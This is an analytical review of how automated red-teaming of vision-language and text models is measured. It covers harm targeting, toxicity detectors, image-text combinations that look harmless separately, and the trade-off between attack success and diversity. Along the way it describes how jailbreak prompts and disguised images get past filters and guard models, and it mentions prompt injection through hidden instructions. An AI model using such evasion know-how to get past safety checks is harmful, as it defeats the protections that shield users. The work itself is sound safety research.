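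If a generator stays on its activity, though, its test cases probably match the specific description more easily than a category name. The same language model writes the activity, the text and the image description, so they are likely to share subjects and vocabulary. A category name is one or two abstract words. RTVLM's include "Politics", "Racial" and "Misc", and probably no question is close in meaning to "Misc".

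A test question's score can change a lot depending on whether it is compared with its specific activity or with the category name. In an invented two-dimensional example, the question has the embedding (4, 3), the activity (3, 4) and the category name (0, 1). The question's cosine similarity is 0.96 with the activity and 0.60 with the category name.

The difference in length between a full prompt and a category name may also add bias. *ESimCSE* (2021), which introduced a method for training sentence embeddings, found that an earlier model's similarity errors differed depending on whether the two sentences were similar in length. The new method reduced that gap from 1.84 to 0.71.

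So the footnote's claim doesn't follow, and for text the bias more likely favours TRUST-VLM. The images are less clear. HADES scored 0.27, slightly above TRUST-VLM, even though it too had only category names to match. Either of two repairs would make the comparison fair: score TRUST-VLM against its six category names as well, or have someone write a specific activity for each case in the other collections. Until then, the gap between 0.76 and 0.39 mixes better targeting with a better-fitting description, and nobody can tell how much of it is which. (A higher score is not always better, since cases that stay very close to one description can't vary much.)

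### A yes-or-no check by a model

A tester can ask a model whether a test case targets the intended harm instead of measuring similarity. The answer is easier to interpret than a cosine similarity score, and the model can take negation and context into account. As with a judge model, its answers need to be checked against human judgments.

TreeTeaming uses a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check each test case for consistency before counting it. The checker receives the image, the text and the description of the assigned strategy, but not the original harmful question, so it can't check whether the case still targets the intended harm.

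In one example from Li and colleagues, the original question was about stirring up hatred against a profession, and the strategy was to create an emotional context. The target described the picture as a child's note about a father who hides things on a computer. The note is emotional, so it fits the strategy, but it is only loosely related to the question.

To test the checker, one annotator labelled 200 cases:

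| | On target, according to the annotator | Off target, according to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passed | 170 | 15 |
| Checker rejected | 3 | 12 |

Li and colleagues report that the checker had a precision of 91.9% (170 of the 185 cases it passed were on target) and a recall of 98.3% (it passed 170 of the 173 on-target cases). Precision was high largely because 173 of the 200 cases were on target to begin with. A checker that passed every case would have had a precision of 86.5% and a recall of 100%, so the real checker raised precision by about five points.

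The checker rarely rejects a good case, but its job is to catch off-target ones, and it caught 12 of 27 (44%). With so few cases, that figure is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 63%. There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how often two people would agree on what counts as off target.

### How filtering changes the failure rate

Removing off-target cases changes the denominator of the failure rate. Suppose the bookshop sends 100 test cases. Of these, 80 are about spoilers and produce 40 failures, and 20 have drifted and produce 2. The failure rate is 42% before filtering and 40 ÷ 80, or 50%, afterwards. The assistant hasn't changed at all. In general:

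rate after filtering = (rate before − share rejected × rate among rejected) ÷ (1 − share rejected)

Li and colleagues ran TreeTeaming with and without the checker:

| Target | Without checker | With checker | Among filtered-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.8% | 87.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 86.2% | 92.0% | 28.4% |

They take this as evidence that fidelity to the strategy predicts success. It does, but perhaps simply because a case that has lost its strategy may have little left that could draw a harmful reply.

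Filtering alone could have raised GPT-4o's rate from 78.8% to 87.6% only if the checker had rejected about 12% of the cases. In the annotated sample it rejected 15 of 200 (7.5%), which would give a calculated rate of 84.0%. The other 3.6 points could be chance, or the GPT-4o run may have contained a higher proportion of off-target cases than the sample. The checker may also have changed the search itself, since TreeTeaming uses measured success rates to choose which strategies to develop.

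The system probably replaced rejected cases instead of dropping them. GPT-4o's published rates in the ten SafeBench categories are all even whole percentages, as they would be if all 50 questions in each category stayed in the denominator. If the replacements succeed as often as the accepted cases, the overall rate is the same either way. But the system gets an extra try at producing a usable case when it replaces a rejected one, and a comparison with a method that gets no replacements should account for this.

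TreeTeaming's checker rightly bases its decision only on the input. A filter that also used the target's reply could reject cases that the target handled safely, allowing the tester to raise the failure rate as high as they liked. A report should give the number of cases generated, the number rejected, and the failure rate with and without the rejected cases.

### Unanswerable questions as a parallel check

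FuzzingRL tests for wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but it has the same problem, because the easiest way to make a VLM fail is to ask something the picture can't answer. Xu and colleagues therefore had people judge whether each question was answerable, and computed the fooling rate only on questions that passed. This checks whether the image and text belong together, which TRUST-VLM's alignment scores don't measure.

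The generator's training also discourages invalid questions, which a reward for wrong answers alone would not do. A question scores 1 if the target answers wrongly, 0 if it answers correctly and −1 if the question is unanswerable.

Of the trained generator's questions, 7.75% were unanswerable, leaving 92.25% valid. Multiplying that share by the fooling rate of 34.47% gives about 32 valid failures per 100 questions written. This figure is more useful to a tester who pays for every question, valid or not.

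The failure rate can rise without the questions getting worse. When Xu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B examples of different ways to vary a question, its fooling rate rose from 6.71% to 14.67% while its unanswerable rate fell from 9.33% to 2.33%.

Having people check every question is expensive, so during training Xu and colleagues used them only for doubtful cases. GPT-4o labelled each answer five times as correct, incorrect or unanswerable. The researchers accepted the majority label if at least 80% of the runs agreed and each of the agreeing runs reported a confidence of at least 0.90. Otherwise a person decided. GPT-4o matched human labels on 88.12% of the confident cases but only 61.14% of the others, so the rule sent people the cases where its labels were less reliable. A tester could use the same approach to decide which test cases people should check for whether they target the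 intended harm.

### Matching the response to the harm

None of these checks covers the response. TRUST-VLM's classifiers can flag a response for any kind of harm, so a round planned around harassment can succeed with a response that is harmful for some other reason, and it still counts as a harassment failure.

The second judge that Li and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini, comes closer to checking for the intended harm. It receives an instruction along with the reply and scores the reply from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the reply does what the user wanted, while a 4 means that it contains prohibited content without directly fulfilling the request. A tester can measure the harm that was asked for by counting only the 5s as failures, since including the 4s would measure harm in general. This works only if the judge receives the original harmful question, because a judge given the disguised text of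 the test case will compare the reply with that text instead.

A tester can also have the judge name the type of harm in each flagged reply and tabulate it against the planned type. If 50 rounds on harassment produce 40 failures, but 15 of those are harmful in some other way, the failure rate for harassment is 50%, not 80%. The other 15 are still worth fixing, but they should be counted under the type of harm they contain.

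## Measuring the toxicity of the test cases

Two test cases can target the same harm and look very different. To get a model to spoil a mystery novel, one customer might demand the murderer's name, while another asks which character most readers misjudge. Test-case toxicity captures this difference by measuring the share of inputs that detectors flag. Evaluators usually report it separately for text and images.

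### Toxic inputs and toxic responses

Papers use the word "toxicity" for both the input and the response, though one can be toxic without the other. Only the input is toxic when the customer demands the name and the assistant refuses, and only the response is toxic when the assistant gives the name in answer to the innocent-looking question. Some papers treat a higher toxicity score as a better result.

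In *Red Team Diffuser*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to make a VLM's responses more toxic. They deliberately chose toxic sentence openings from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, asked LLaVA-1.5 to continue them, and rewarded the generator for pictures that made the continuations more toxic. Detoxify, a text classifier, flagged 58.01% of the replies without a picture and 68.70% with pictures from the best version of the generator. This rise of 10.69 percentage points is the paper's main result.

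Input toxicity can also raise a response's score. In the paper's opening example, LLaVA repeats the toxic sentence before continuing it, and the reward formula scores the whole reply. Part of the 58.01% may therefore come from the toxicity of the inputs.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, also score continuations. Detoxify flagged 31.36% of LLaVA's replies with their images and 5.20% with text alone. That text-only rate is far below the 58.01% in the earlier work, although both used RealToxicityPrompts. Wang and colleagues chose a subset known to provoke toxic continuations, while Mao and colleagues sampled the general collection. (They also tested different versions of LLaVA, which may explain some of the gap.) To isolate what the image contributes, Mao and colleagues define a net score:

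net toxicity = toxicity of the reply to text and image − toxicity of the reply to text alone

Applying this calculation to the rates above gives 10.7 points for Red Team Diffuser and 26.2 for STARE. Neither figure measures the toxicity of the inputs.

### Why testers want low toxicity

One reason to measure toxicity is to check whether the test cases include harmless prompts like those ordinary users write. *ART*, which tests text-to-image models, argues that most people mean no harm, but some of them still get a violent or sexual picture from a harmless prompt. A test made only of openly harmful prompts would miss these failures. Chen and colleagues make the same argument for VLMs, and add that attacks that depend on toxic inputs have little practical value because filters easily catch them.

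Harmlessly worded prompts can still differ from what ordinary users write, though. *ART* tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, on 255 everyday photo captions, and 6.27% of them led to at least one flagged picture in five tries. The rate was 56.25% for its own prompts, which a language model steers towards a category of harm while keeping the wording clean. An ordinary user's risk is probably much closer to 6.27%.

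The argument about filters also doesn't fit well with most of Chen and colleagues' tests, which they ran with the filters off. Without a filter, an openly harmful request directly tests whether the model itself refuses. The model's own refusal matters whenever a filter fails, and for open models, which anyone can run without one.

The main objection to preferring low-toxicity test cases is that people who intend harm may make harmful requests openly. Li and colleagues sent the SafeBench questions undisguised to the models they tested. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful replies to 15% of them and Gemma 3 to 12.4%, while GPT-4o gave almost none. A tester who removes every overt case to improve the toxicity score can't detect these differences in how the models handle openly harmful requests.

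A test set can serve both purposes if the tester groups the overt cases separately and reports their failure rate separately. If the bookshop deliberately includes 20 blunt demands among 100 test cases, a text toxicity of about 20% is intended, and lowering it would make the test worse.

### One alarm is enough

TRUST-VLM uses the same detectors as *ART*, four for text and six for images. The text detectors are two classifiers for toxic language, one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" (NSFW) prompts, and Llama Guard 2. The image detectors include two for NSFW pictures, Stable Diffusion's safety filter, Q16 (a general detector of inappropriate images), and a retrained version of Q16. A text or image counts as toxic if any of its detectors flags it.

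This rule misses few toxic items, but it combines the false alarms of all the detectors, as the rule for TRUST-VLM's two response classifiers does. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless items and their errors are independent, the four text detectors would flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of harmless texts, and the six image detectors would flag 26.5% of harmless images. Adding a detector can raise the score but never lower it, so scores based on different numbers of detectors are not comparable. This includes the text and image scores of the same method.

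The real text detectors do better than this example. On the 255 everyday captions in *ART*, one detector raised three false alarms, another raised four, and the other two raised none. The rule flagged seven captions, or 2.7%, so no caption set off two detectors. False alarms were rare, but the lack of overlap is the worst case for a rule that needs only one detector to flag a caption, because each false alarm adds another flagged caption.

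Most of the prompts that *ART* generated for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted as toxic also set off only one detector. The rule flagged 222 of 1,785 prompts (12.4%), and the four detectors raised 269 alarms in total, so at least 175 of the flagged prompts must have set off just one. If the rule had required two alarms, it would have flagged at most 2.6% of the prompts.

Whether one alarm should be enough to count a prompt as toxic depends on what the score is for. *ART* also used this kind of rule to build a training set of safe prompts, where a false alarm only meant discarding a safe prompt. When the rule is used to compute a published toxicity score, every false alarm makes the method look worse.

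Fairness is another argument for the rule. *ART* notes that people from North America labelled most of Q16's training data, while three authors from Asia labelled the data for two other image detectors. The two groups disagreed about some images. Under a majority rule, an image that offends only one group could be classified as harmless.

### TRUST-VLM's toxicity scores

Chen and colleagues report these scores for test cases used on LLaVA-1.5:

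| Test cases | Text toxicity | Image toxicity | Text, image or both flagged (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST-VLM | 11.67% | 51.00% | 51% to 63% |
| JailBreakV-28K | 5.33% | 57.67% | 58% to 63% |
| RTVLM | 25.33% | 58.17% | 58% to 84% |

The last column matters most for a product that filters both the text and the image, because flagging either one would block the whole test case. Its exact value depends on how often the flagged texts and flagged images belong to the same case, which separate scores don't show.

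TRUST-VLM has the lowest image toxicity, but its lead over JailBreakV-28K may be due to chance. Their scores correspond to 153 and 173 flagged images out of 300 each. The 95% interval for the gap, calculated from these counts, runs from about −1 to 15 percentage points. JailBreakV-28K does better on text toxicity, and that gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

Chen and colleagues explain that jailbreak prompts typically surround normal text with meaningless additions, which keeps toxicity low but makes the prompt hard to read and easy to detect. If so, the collection with the lowest text toxicity is not the hardest to filter, because a filter that looks for gibberish would catch prompts that a toxicity detector misses.

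The text scores may also cover different parts of the prompt. As with diversity, TRUST-VLM's detailed plots cover only the two generated hints, but the fixed template contains the actual request, and a real filter would read both. If the main score also covers only the hints, the 11.67% applies only to the part of the prompt designed to be subtle.

False alarms probably explain only a little of the 51% for images. *ART* generated 1,240 images from the everyday captions that had passed its text detectors, and the six image detectors raised 24 alarms, so they flagged fewer than 2% of the images. The rate is probably higher for harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones. TRUST-VLM also tells its generator to put harmful content into the image without making it too obvious, so a high score is expected. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method can get past various content filters. That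 may hold for each detector alone, but a filter that combined all six would stop half of the images.

### HADES under two sets of detectors

HADES, the attack that optimises image and text together, has toxicity scores from both papers:

| Measured by | Detectors | Text toxicity | Image toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Four for text, six for images | 83.00% | 99.00% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 for text, GPT-4o for images | 91.46% | 97.63% |

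Both papers find HADES extremely toxic, so the choice of detectors doesn't affect the overall verdict. The text scores still differ by more than eight points, and unexpectedly, one detector flagged more than four did together. Llama Guard 3 may be stricter than the other four combined, or the test cases may have been different. Chen and colleagues ran HADES's public code, while Li and colleagues used its developers' ready-made cases. Running both sets of detectors on the same cases would show whether the detectors explain the difference.

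Wang and colleagues ran two detectors on the same material, but they scored the models' responses rather than the test cases. With text prompts alone, Detoxify flagged 58.01% of LLaVA's replies and Perspective API, Google's toxicity service, flagged 53.03%. On Gemini's replies, Perspective flagged more, at 78.26% to Detoxify's 76.23%. A fixed correction would therefore not convert one detector's rates into the other's.

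The choice of detectors matters more when the scores are further from 100%. The abstract of Li and colleagues credits TreeTeaming with "an average toxicity reduction of 23.09%". TreeTeaming scored 6.63% for text and 9.86% for images, and TRUST-VLM scored 11.67% and 51%. The gaps are 5.04 and 41.14 points, which average 23.09. But the TRUST-VLM figures come from the original paper, which used ten detectors and counted the text or image as toxic if any one of its detectors flagged it. TreeTeaming was scored with one detector for text and one for images. The smaller number of detectors may account for some of the reduction, but Llama Guard 3 could also be stricter on text, as the HADES scores suggest. Finding out how much of the reduction is real would require rescoring one of the two sets with the other's detectors.

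The four attacks with fixed text have a text toxicity of 0.00% in the same comparison, where their score could only have been 0% or 100%. FigStep's harmful questions are in its pictures, and GPT-4o flagged 60.52% of those. MML uses transformed versions of the same kind of picture, and GPT-4o flagged only 15.81%. The questions were just as harmful, but the detector didn't recognise them. (As a target, with instructions for reading the pictures, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to nearly all of them.)

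The two reasons for wanting low toxicity are separate. MML's low score is good evidence that its pictures get past a detector, but no evidence that they resemble what ordinary people send. TreeTeaming's tools can also rotate, blur and recolour images, so disguise may partly explain its 9.86% score.

### When harmless parts combine

Scoring text and images separately misses test cases that are harmful only in combination. When the customer photographs a list of suspects with one name circled and asks "Am I right?", the picture and the sentence are each harmless, but together they are a request for the ending. Even perfect text and image detectors would pass this test case and give it a toxicity of zero.

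HoliSafe, a benchmark that *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses, sorts its cases by which part is unsafe. Four of its five groups can lead to a harmful response:

| Image | Text | What perfect separate detectors would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Nothing |
| Unsafe | Safe | The image |
| Safe | Unsafe | The text |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Both |

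The same paper uses SIUO, short for "safe inputs but unsafe output", which consists entirely of cases like those in the top row. Many of TRUST-VLM's cases are probably like this too, because the method builds each round around a harmful activity and spreads hints across the text and the image. A person who saw the text and image together would presumably object to far more than 11.67% of TRUST-VLM's cases.

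Building a benchmark for joint harm is difficult because the text tends to reveal the harm, a problem *VLSBench* (2024) calls visual leakage. It compared text-only safety training with multimodal training on three VLMs and found that simple text-only training was enough to do well on several multimodal safety benchmarks, including JailBreakV-28K and SafeBench, the source of TreeTeaming's questions. The harm in JailBreakV-28K is therefore probably recognisable from the text, yet TRUST-VLM's four text detectors flagged only 5.33% of the dataset, so they may well have missed most of the harm.

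*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) guards against leakage with a "text-only reader test", which requires the question to look harmless to someone who never sees the image. Other recent benchmarks use the same idea in their categories. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) has a category for safe images and safe text that are harmful together, and *UniSAFE* (2026) puts one part of a harmful instruction in the image and the rest in the text. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2025), which *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) cites, examines the limits of joint understanding more generally.

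Passing the text-only test is still not enough, because the image alone can give the answer away. If every photograph in a benchmark appears only in harmful cases or only in harmless ones, a detector can ignore the questions and score perfectly. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) closes both shortcuts by combining two images with two requests. In the bookshop, a group of four might look like this:

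| Photograph | "What typeface is this?" | "Can you read this to me?" |
|---|---|---|
| First page of the novel | Harmless | Harmless |
| Last page of the novel | Harmless | Spoiler |

A detector that receives only the image must give both last-page cases the same score, so it can pick out the spoiler at most half of the time. A detector that receives only the text has the same problem with the two requests to read aloud. In the paper's groups, which cross safe and hazardous scenes with requests to observe or to act, no rule based on the image or the text alone can rank the unsafe case first in more than 50% of groups. A classifier trained on a VLM's internal representation of image and text together ranked it first in 95.8%. The information needed to recognise joint harm was therefore present inside the model, though a finished detector may not use it.

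Results for finished detectors, often called guard models, are much less encouraging. *SingGuard* (2026) compares several on images alone, using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect detector. No model scored above 0.87 on hateful memes, where the caption is part of the image and is often hateful only in combination with the rest of it. Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard model for images and text, scored 0.1875 on violent images and 0.0025 on weapons. SingGuard, whose developers ran the comparison, scored 1.0 on the same violence test. Two testers, one using Llama Guard 3 Vision and the other SingGuard, could report very different image toxicity for the same test cases.

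Some guard models are now trained to detect harm that arises from image and text together, including ShieldVLM, which learned from 4,200 samples. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tested detectors on harmless images with harmless captions that become harmful only in combination. Training on labelled examples helped substantially with similar cases but transferred poorly to other kinds of harm. A red-teaming generator is supposed to produce cases unlike earlier ones, so a guard model's benchmark score may overstate how well it measures their toxicity. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) examines false alarms, using attacks designed to make ShieldVLM and three other guard models flag safe inputs.

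*Omni-UBench* (2026) asks guard models to consider the risks in each part and in their combination, but it collects a single verdict. Separate verdicts are more useful for measuring toxicity. A tester can get them from people by extending the text-only reader test so that one person sees the text, another sees the image, and a third sees both. Suppose they review 100 of the bookshop's test cases and object to 5 texts, 10 images and 60 complete cases. The usual toxicity scores would be 5% for text and 10% for images, but at least 45 of the cases would be harmful only in combination.

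## Why searching for failures reduces diversity

An evaluator can compute each of the four measures separately, but training a generator to do well on one often makes it worse on another. The clearest conflict is between the failure detection rate and diversity. Suppose the bookshop's assistant often names the murderer when the generator asks about a novel's characters. If only spoilers earn a reward, training will favor questions about characters over all others, because the others are more likely to get a harmless reply.

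### The best mix under a penalty

If reinforcement learning rewards only success, the best possible generator sends nothing but the type of test case with the highest success rate. Trainers usually hold it back by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which also keeps the text readable. The generator then maximises:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting distribution

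The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the cases that the new generator writes. It is 0 if the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets how heavily a change is penalized.

To find the best mix, imagine moving a little probability from one case to another. Apart from a constant, adding probability to a case gains its reward minus β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability). At the optimum this gain must be the same for every case, since otherwise another small move would still help. Solving for the new probability gives:

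new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Say the bookshop's untrained generator asks about the plot 60% of the time, about whether a book is worth finishing 30% of the time, and about the characters 10% of the time. These questions produce spoilers at rates of 20%, 30% and 80%, so the overall success rate is 29%. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the three shares by e², e³ and e⁸, or about 7.4, 20 and 2,981. After scaling, character questions make up 96.6% of the total. The table shows the result for several values of β (arithmetic, with invented success rates):

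| β | Plot | Worth finishing | Characters | Success rate | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 29% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 16% | 33% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 28% | 26% | 38% | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 16% | 65% | 60% | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 96.6% | 78% | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 80% | 0.00 |

Entropy here is the Shannon entropy of the shares of the three question types, and its maximum is ln 3, or 1.10. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of question types, which falls from 2.5 before training to 1.2 at β = 0.1.

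Diversity rises at first, because the most successful type was also the rarest and the early changes even out the mix. Success more than doubles by β = 0.2 with almost no loss of entropy. Most of the loss comes after that, and the last two points of success remove nearly all the remaining diversity.

The penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point but doesn't reward diversity. A generator that was narrow before training will therefore stay narrow under a strong penalty.

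Training can also reduce diversity more than the formula predicts, because a generator learns only from the cases it has tried. Under the formula, two equally successful types of question keep their original ratio. In practice, if the untrained model writes a particular question once in 1,000 cases, a batch of 100 has a 90% chance of missing it, while the generator is rewarded for common questions in every batch. Hong and colleagues write that in earlier methods, once training has found a few effective test cases, it reinforces them and the generator soon produces little else.

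### The first results

Early work on automated red-teaming already showed this loss of diversity. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested a 280-billion-parameter chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model. They first had a generator write half a million questions without training it for the task, and 3.7% of the questions drew offensive replies. They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning under penalties of different strengths.

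With the weakest penalty, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator had converged on questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers for an earlier dataset.

The two penalties had similar weights, 0.3 and 0.4, with the remaining 0.7 or 0.6 given to the reward. This works out to a β of 0.43 or 0.67. The reward was −ln(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, rather than the success rate. It is 2.3 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 99%. If training had reached the optimum, it would have favoured a 99% question over a 90% question by a factor of about 215 under the weaker penalty and about 32 under the stronger one. Because the reward keeps rising as the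 classifier becomes more certain, it adds to the pressure to repeat the single best question.

Perez and colleagues also tried gentler methods, such as showing the generator examples of questions that had caused failures. That raised the success rate with little change in diversity. None of the main approaches, including human testing, beat another on both success rate and diversity.

### Rewards for novelty

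The obvious remedy is to reward the generator for trying something new. In 2024, Hong and colleagues added a reward for test cases that differ from all earlier ones in both wording and meaning. Even a question that gets a high reward at first then gets a lower one each time the generator repeats it.

A simplified version of the bookshop example drops the KL penalty and instead subtracts from each question's reward the share of recent questions of the same type. The mix then settles at 10% plot, 20% worth finishing and 70% characters, because each type's net reward is 0.1 (0.2 − 0.1, 0.3 − 0.2 and 0.8 − 0.7). This mix gives a success rate of 64% and an entropy of 0.80, compared with 80% and 0 for a generator rewarded only for success.

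In this example a novelty reward can only trade success for variety, because there are only three types. In practice it may also lead the generator to effective questions that it would never have tried otherwise. Hong and colleagues found some evidence of this. When the task was to continue film reviews, their method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on success and had much higher diversity. When the target followed instructions, their method did better on both.

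Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the job in two. A language model first writes a varied list of goals, and the generator then learns to attack each one. In the full method it makes several attempts per goal and earns more if each attempt differs from the ones before. The team, at OpenAI, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023:

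| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards, after Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for varied style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

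The first two rows show the extremes of the conflict. All three versions with separate goals beat the curiosity method on both measures, but the curiosity method's place in the table is uncertain because its success rate varied so much between its three training runs (plus or minus 42 points). Beutel and colleagues also note that the curiosity method's attacks look fairly uniform to a human reader, despite the higher score.

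They multiplied the rewards instead of adding them, to stop the generator from optimising only one. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36. Adding the same scores gives 1.0 and 1.2, a much smaller relative advantage for the balanced attack. They also had to penalise length, because the generator could raise its diversity by padding its attacks with arbitrary text.

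The success rates count a reply as a success if a moderation model finds any kind of harm in it. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the goal assigned to the attack, the rates fell to 0% for plain reinforcement learning, 1% for curiosity, 15% for separate goals with one attempt and 3% for separate goals with several attempts. The generators had mostly elicited whatever the moderation model flagged, regardless of their goals. Some of the variety in the last two rows therefore comes from attacks that did not meet their assigned goals.

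Their other experiment used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or tool output that the model reads. Each goal had its own check, and there was no general reward. The success rate rose from 2% without training to 42% with several attempts, while diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. A general reward, such as "any harmful reply", allows the generator to repeat one attack for everything, but one attack can't satisfy hundreds of different checks, which probably explains why diversity fell so little.

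How much diversity lowers the success rate also depends on how success is measured. When only the best of the ten attempts for each goal was counted, plain reinforcement learning and the full method both reached 100%, so the extra diversity did not lower the success rate.

### Recent evidence from text models

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the loss of diversity during training. Training alternated between a generator based on Qwen2.5-14B, which learned to attack, and a target based on Phi-4-mini, which learned to refuse. The generator was rewarded only for successful attacks, with a very light KL penalty. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, with two generator updates per round.

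The study introduces a measure called Attack Diversity Retention (ADR). At each checkpoint the generator writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. For every request, the evaluator averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of attacks. The measure is then:

ADR = sum of these averages after training ÷ sum of these averages before training

A value of 1 means the attacks on each request are as spread out as before, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. ADR compares each attack only with others on the same request, so a varied list of requests can't inflate the result. But this also means ADR can't detect a generator that uses the same eight tricks on every request.

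| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after round 12, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success, before → after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Largest strategy family's share of successes at the end | 79% | 63% | 32% |

In all three of Tava's runs, first-try success rose by 58 to 81 points while diversity fell by more than a third from its initial level. Tava measured success against the original target, so a change in the target's defences can't explain the increase.

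Diversity rose at first in two of the runs, reaching 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two in run 2. A possible reason, as the bookshop table illustrates, is that moving towards a rare but effective type evens out the mix before narrowing it. The strategy labels are consistent with this, since the family of strategies that produced 63% of the late successes across the three runs accounted for none of the 20 successes before training. If run 1 had stopped after round 4, its results would have shown success rising from 4% to 42% and diversity increasing slightly.

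Part of the later decline in diversity comes from the attacks getting longer. They roughly doubled in length in runs 1 and 3, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, as they did here even before training. Comparing attacks of similar length removes about a fifth of the measured decline (arithmetic). This correction is rough because nearly all the late attacks in those two runs fell into the longest group, which has no upper limit.

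The last row of the table shows that relying on ADR alone can be misleading. Runs 1 and 3 both ended with an ADR of 0.63, but a single family produced 79% of the successes in run 1, while four families produced most of them in run 3. The family labels come from an automated comparison of embeddings, and nobody checked them by hand.

The study also had no comparison run with a fixed target, so it can't separate the effect of rewarding success from the effect of training against a changing opponent. Tava decided when to stop after seeing results that already pointed to a loss of diversity, and did not run the planned test on new requests.

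*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss of diversity. The NVIDIA team trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for many kinds of goal, and its success rate on the goals used in training rose from 33.9% to 85%. On average, successful attacks from the untrained model were only slightly more diverse than those from the best trained models. Much of the diversity probably came from the prompts rather than the generator, since each of the 36,220 training prompts named a specific example of a goal and a way to approach it. In early experiments with a single goal and a simple automatic check, the generator typically learned less complex attacks and more often exploited gaps in the check.

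Among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks. This is consistent with the mechanism, which describes the effect of optimizing one generator more strongly for success. When different models are compared, a better-trained one can be both more successful and more diverse.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for diversity. In one setting, this reward slightly lowered success on the training goals, raised success on new goals, and made successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's. In the setting that had worked best without it, training collapsed and success on the training goals fell extremely low. They gave the two rewards equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other weights.

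The design of the reward may have contributed to the loss of diversity. The reward was higher for attacks that differed from a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model, but it did not depend on whether they differed from the generator's own recent attacks. A generator could therefore earn the full reward by repeating one attack that was very different from the fixed set.

### Rewarding variety only in attacks that work

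In *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes attacks that unfold over several messages and receives a diversity reward only for attacks that pass a threshold for effectiveness. One part of the reward is higher for strategies that are rare among the current attempts on the same request. Another is higher for attacks whose content differs from that of the other attempts.

They removed these parts one at a time and tested each version on 30 harmful requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and five attempts per request:

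| Version | First-try success | Success within five tries | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| No reward for rare strategies | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| No reward for different content | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| Threshold for the diversity reward set to zero | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

With the threshold at zero, the generator could earn the reward with attacks that achieved very little. Diversity rose, but first-try success fell by 25 points. The number of requests with a successful attack within five tries fell much less, from 28 to 26. That drop would make little difference to a developer who needs only one working attack per request.

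Removing either of the other rewards lowered both first-try success and diversity, which a simple trade-off between them wouldn't predict. But the differences in success are small for a test of this size. The percentages are consistent with 150 attempts, and a difference between 100 and 86 successes could be chance.

Song and colleagues also varied the overall weight of the diversity rewards. Success within five tries was 100% at a weight of 0.25, 93.3% at 0.7 and 73.3% at 1.5. A moderate weight therefore reduced success only slightly, and the conflict between success and diversity became serious only at the higher weight.

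In the main comparison on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, CoFiBreak succeeded on the first try in 82.7% of cases, with a diversity of 0.363. SEMA, a similar method that rewards only success, succeeded in 77.2%, with a diversity of 0.174. But when the same attacks were sent to GPT-5-mini, SEMA had the higher success rate on AdvBench, at 26.9% within ten tries compared with 20.0% for CoFiBreak.

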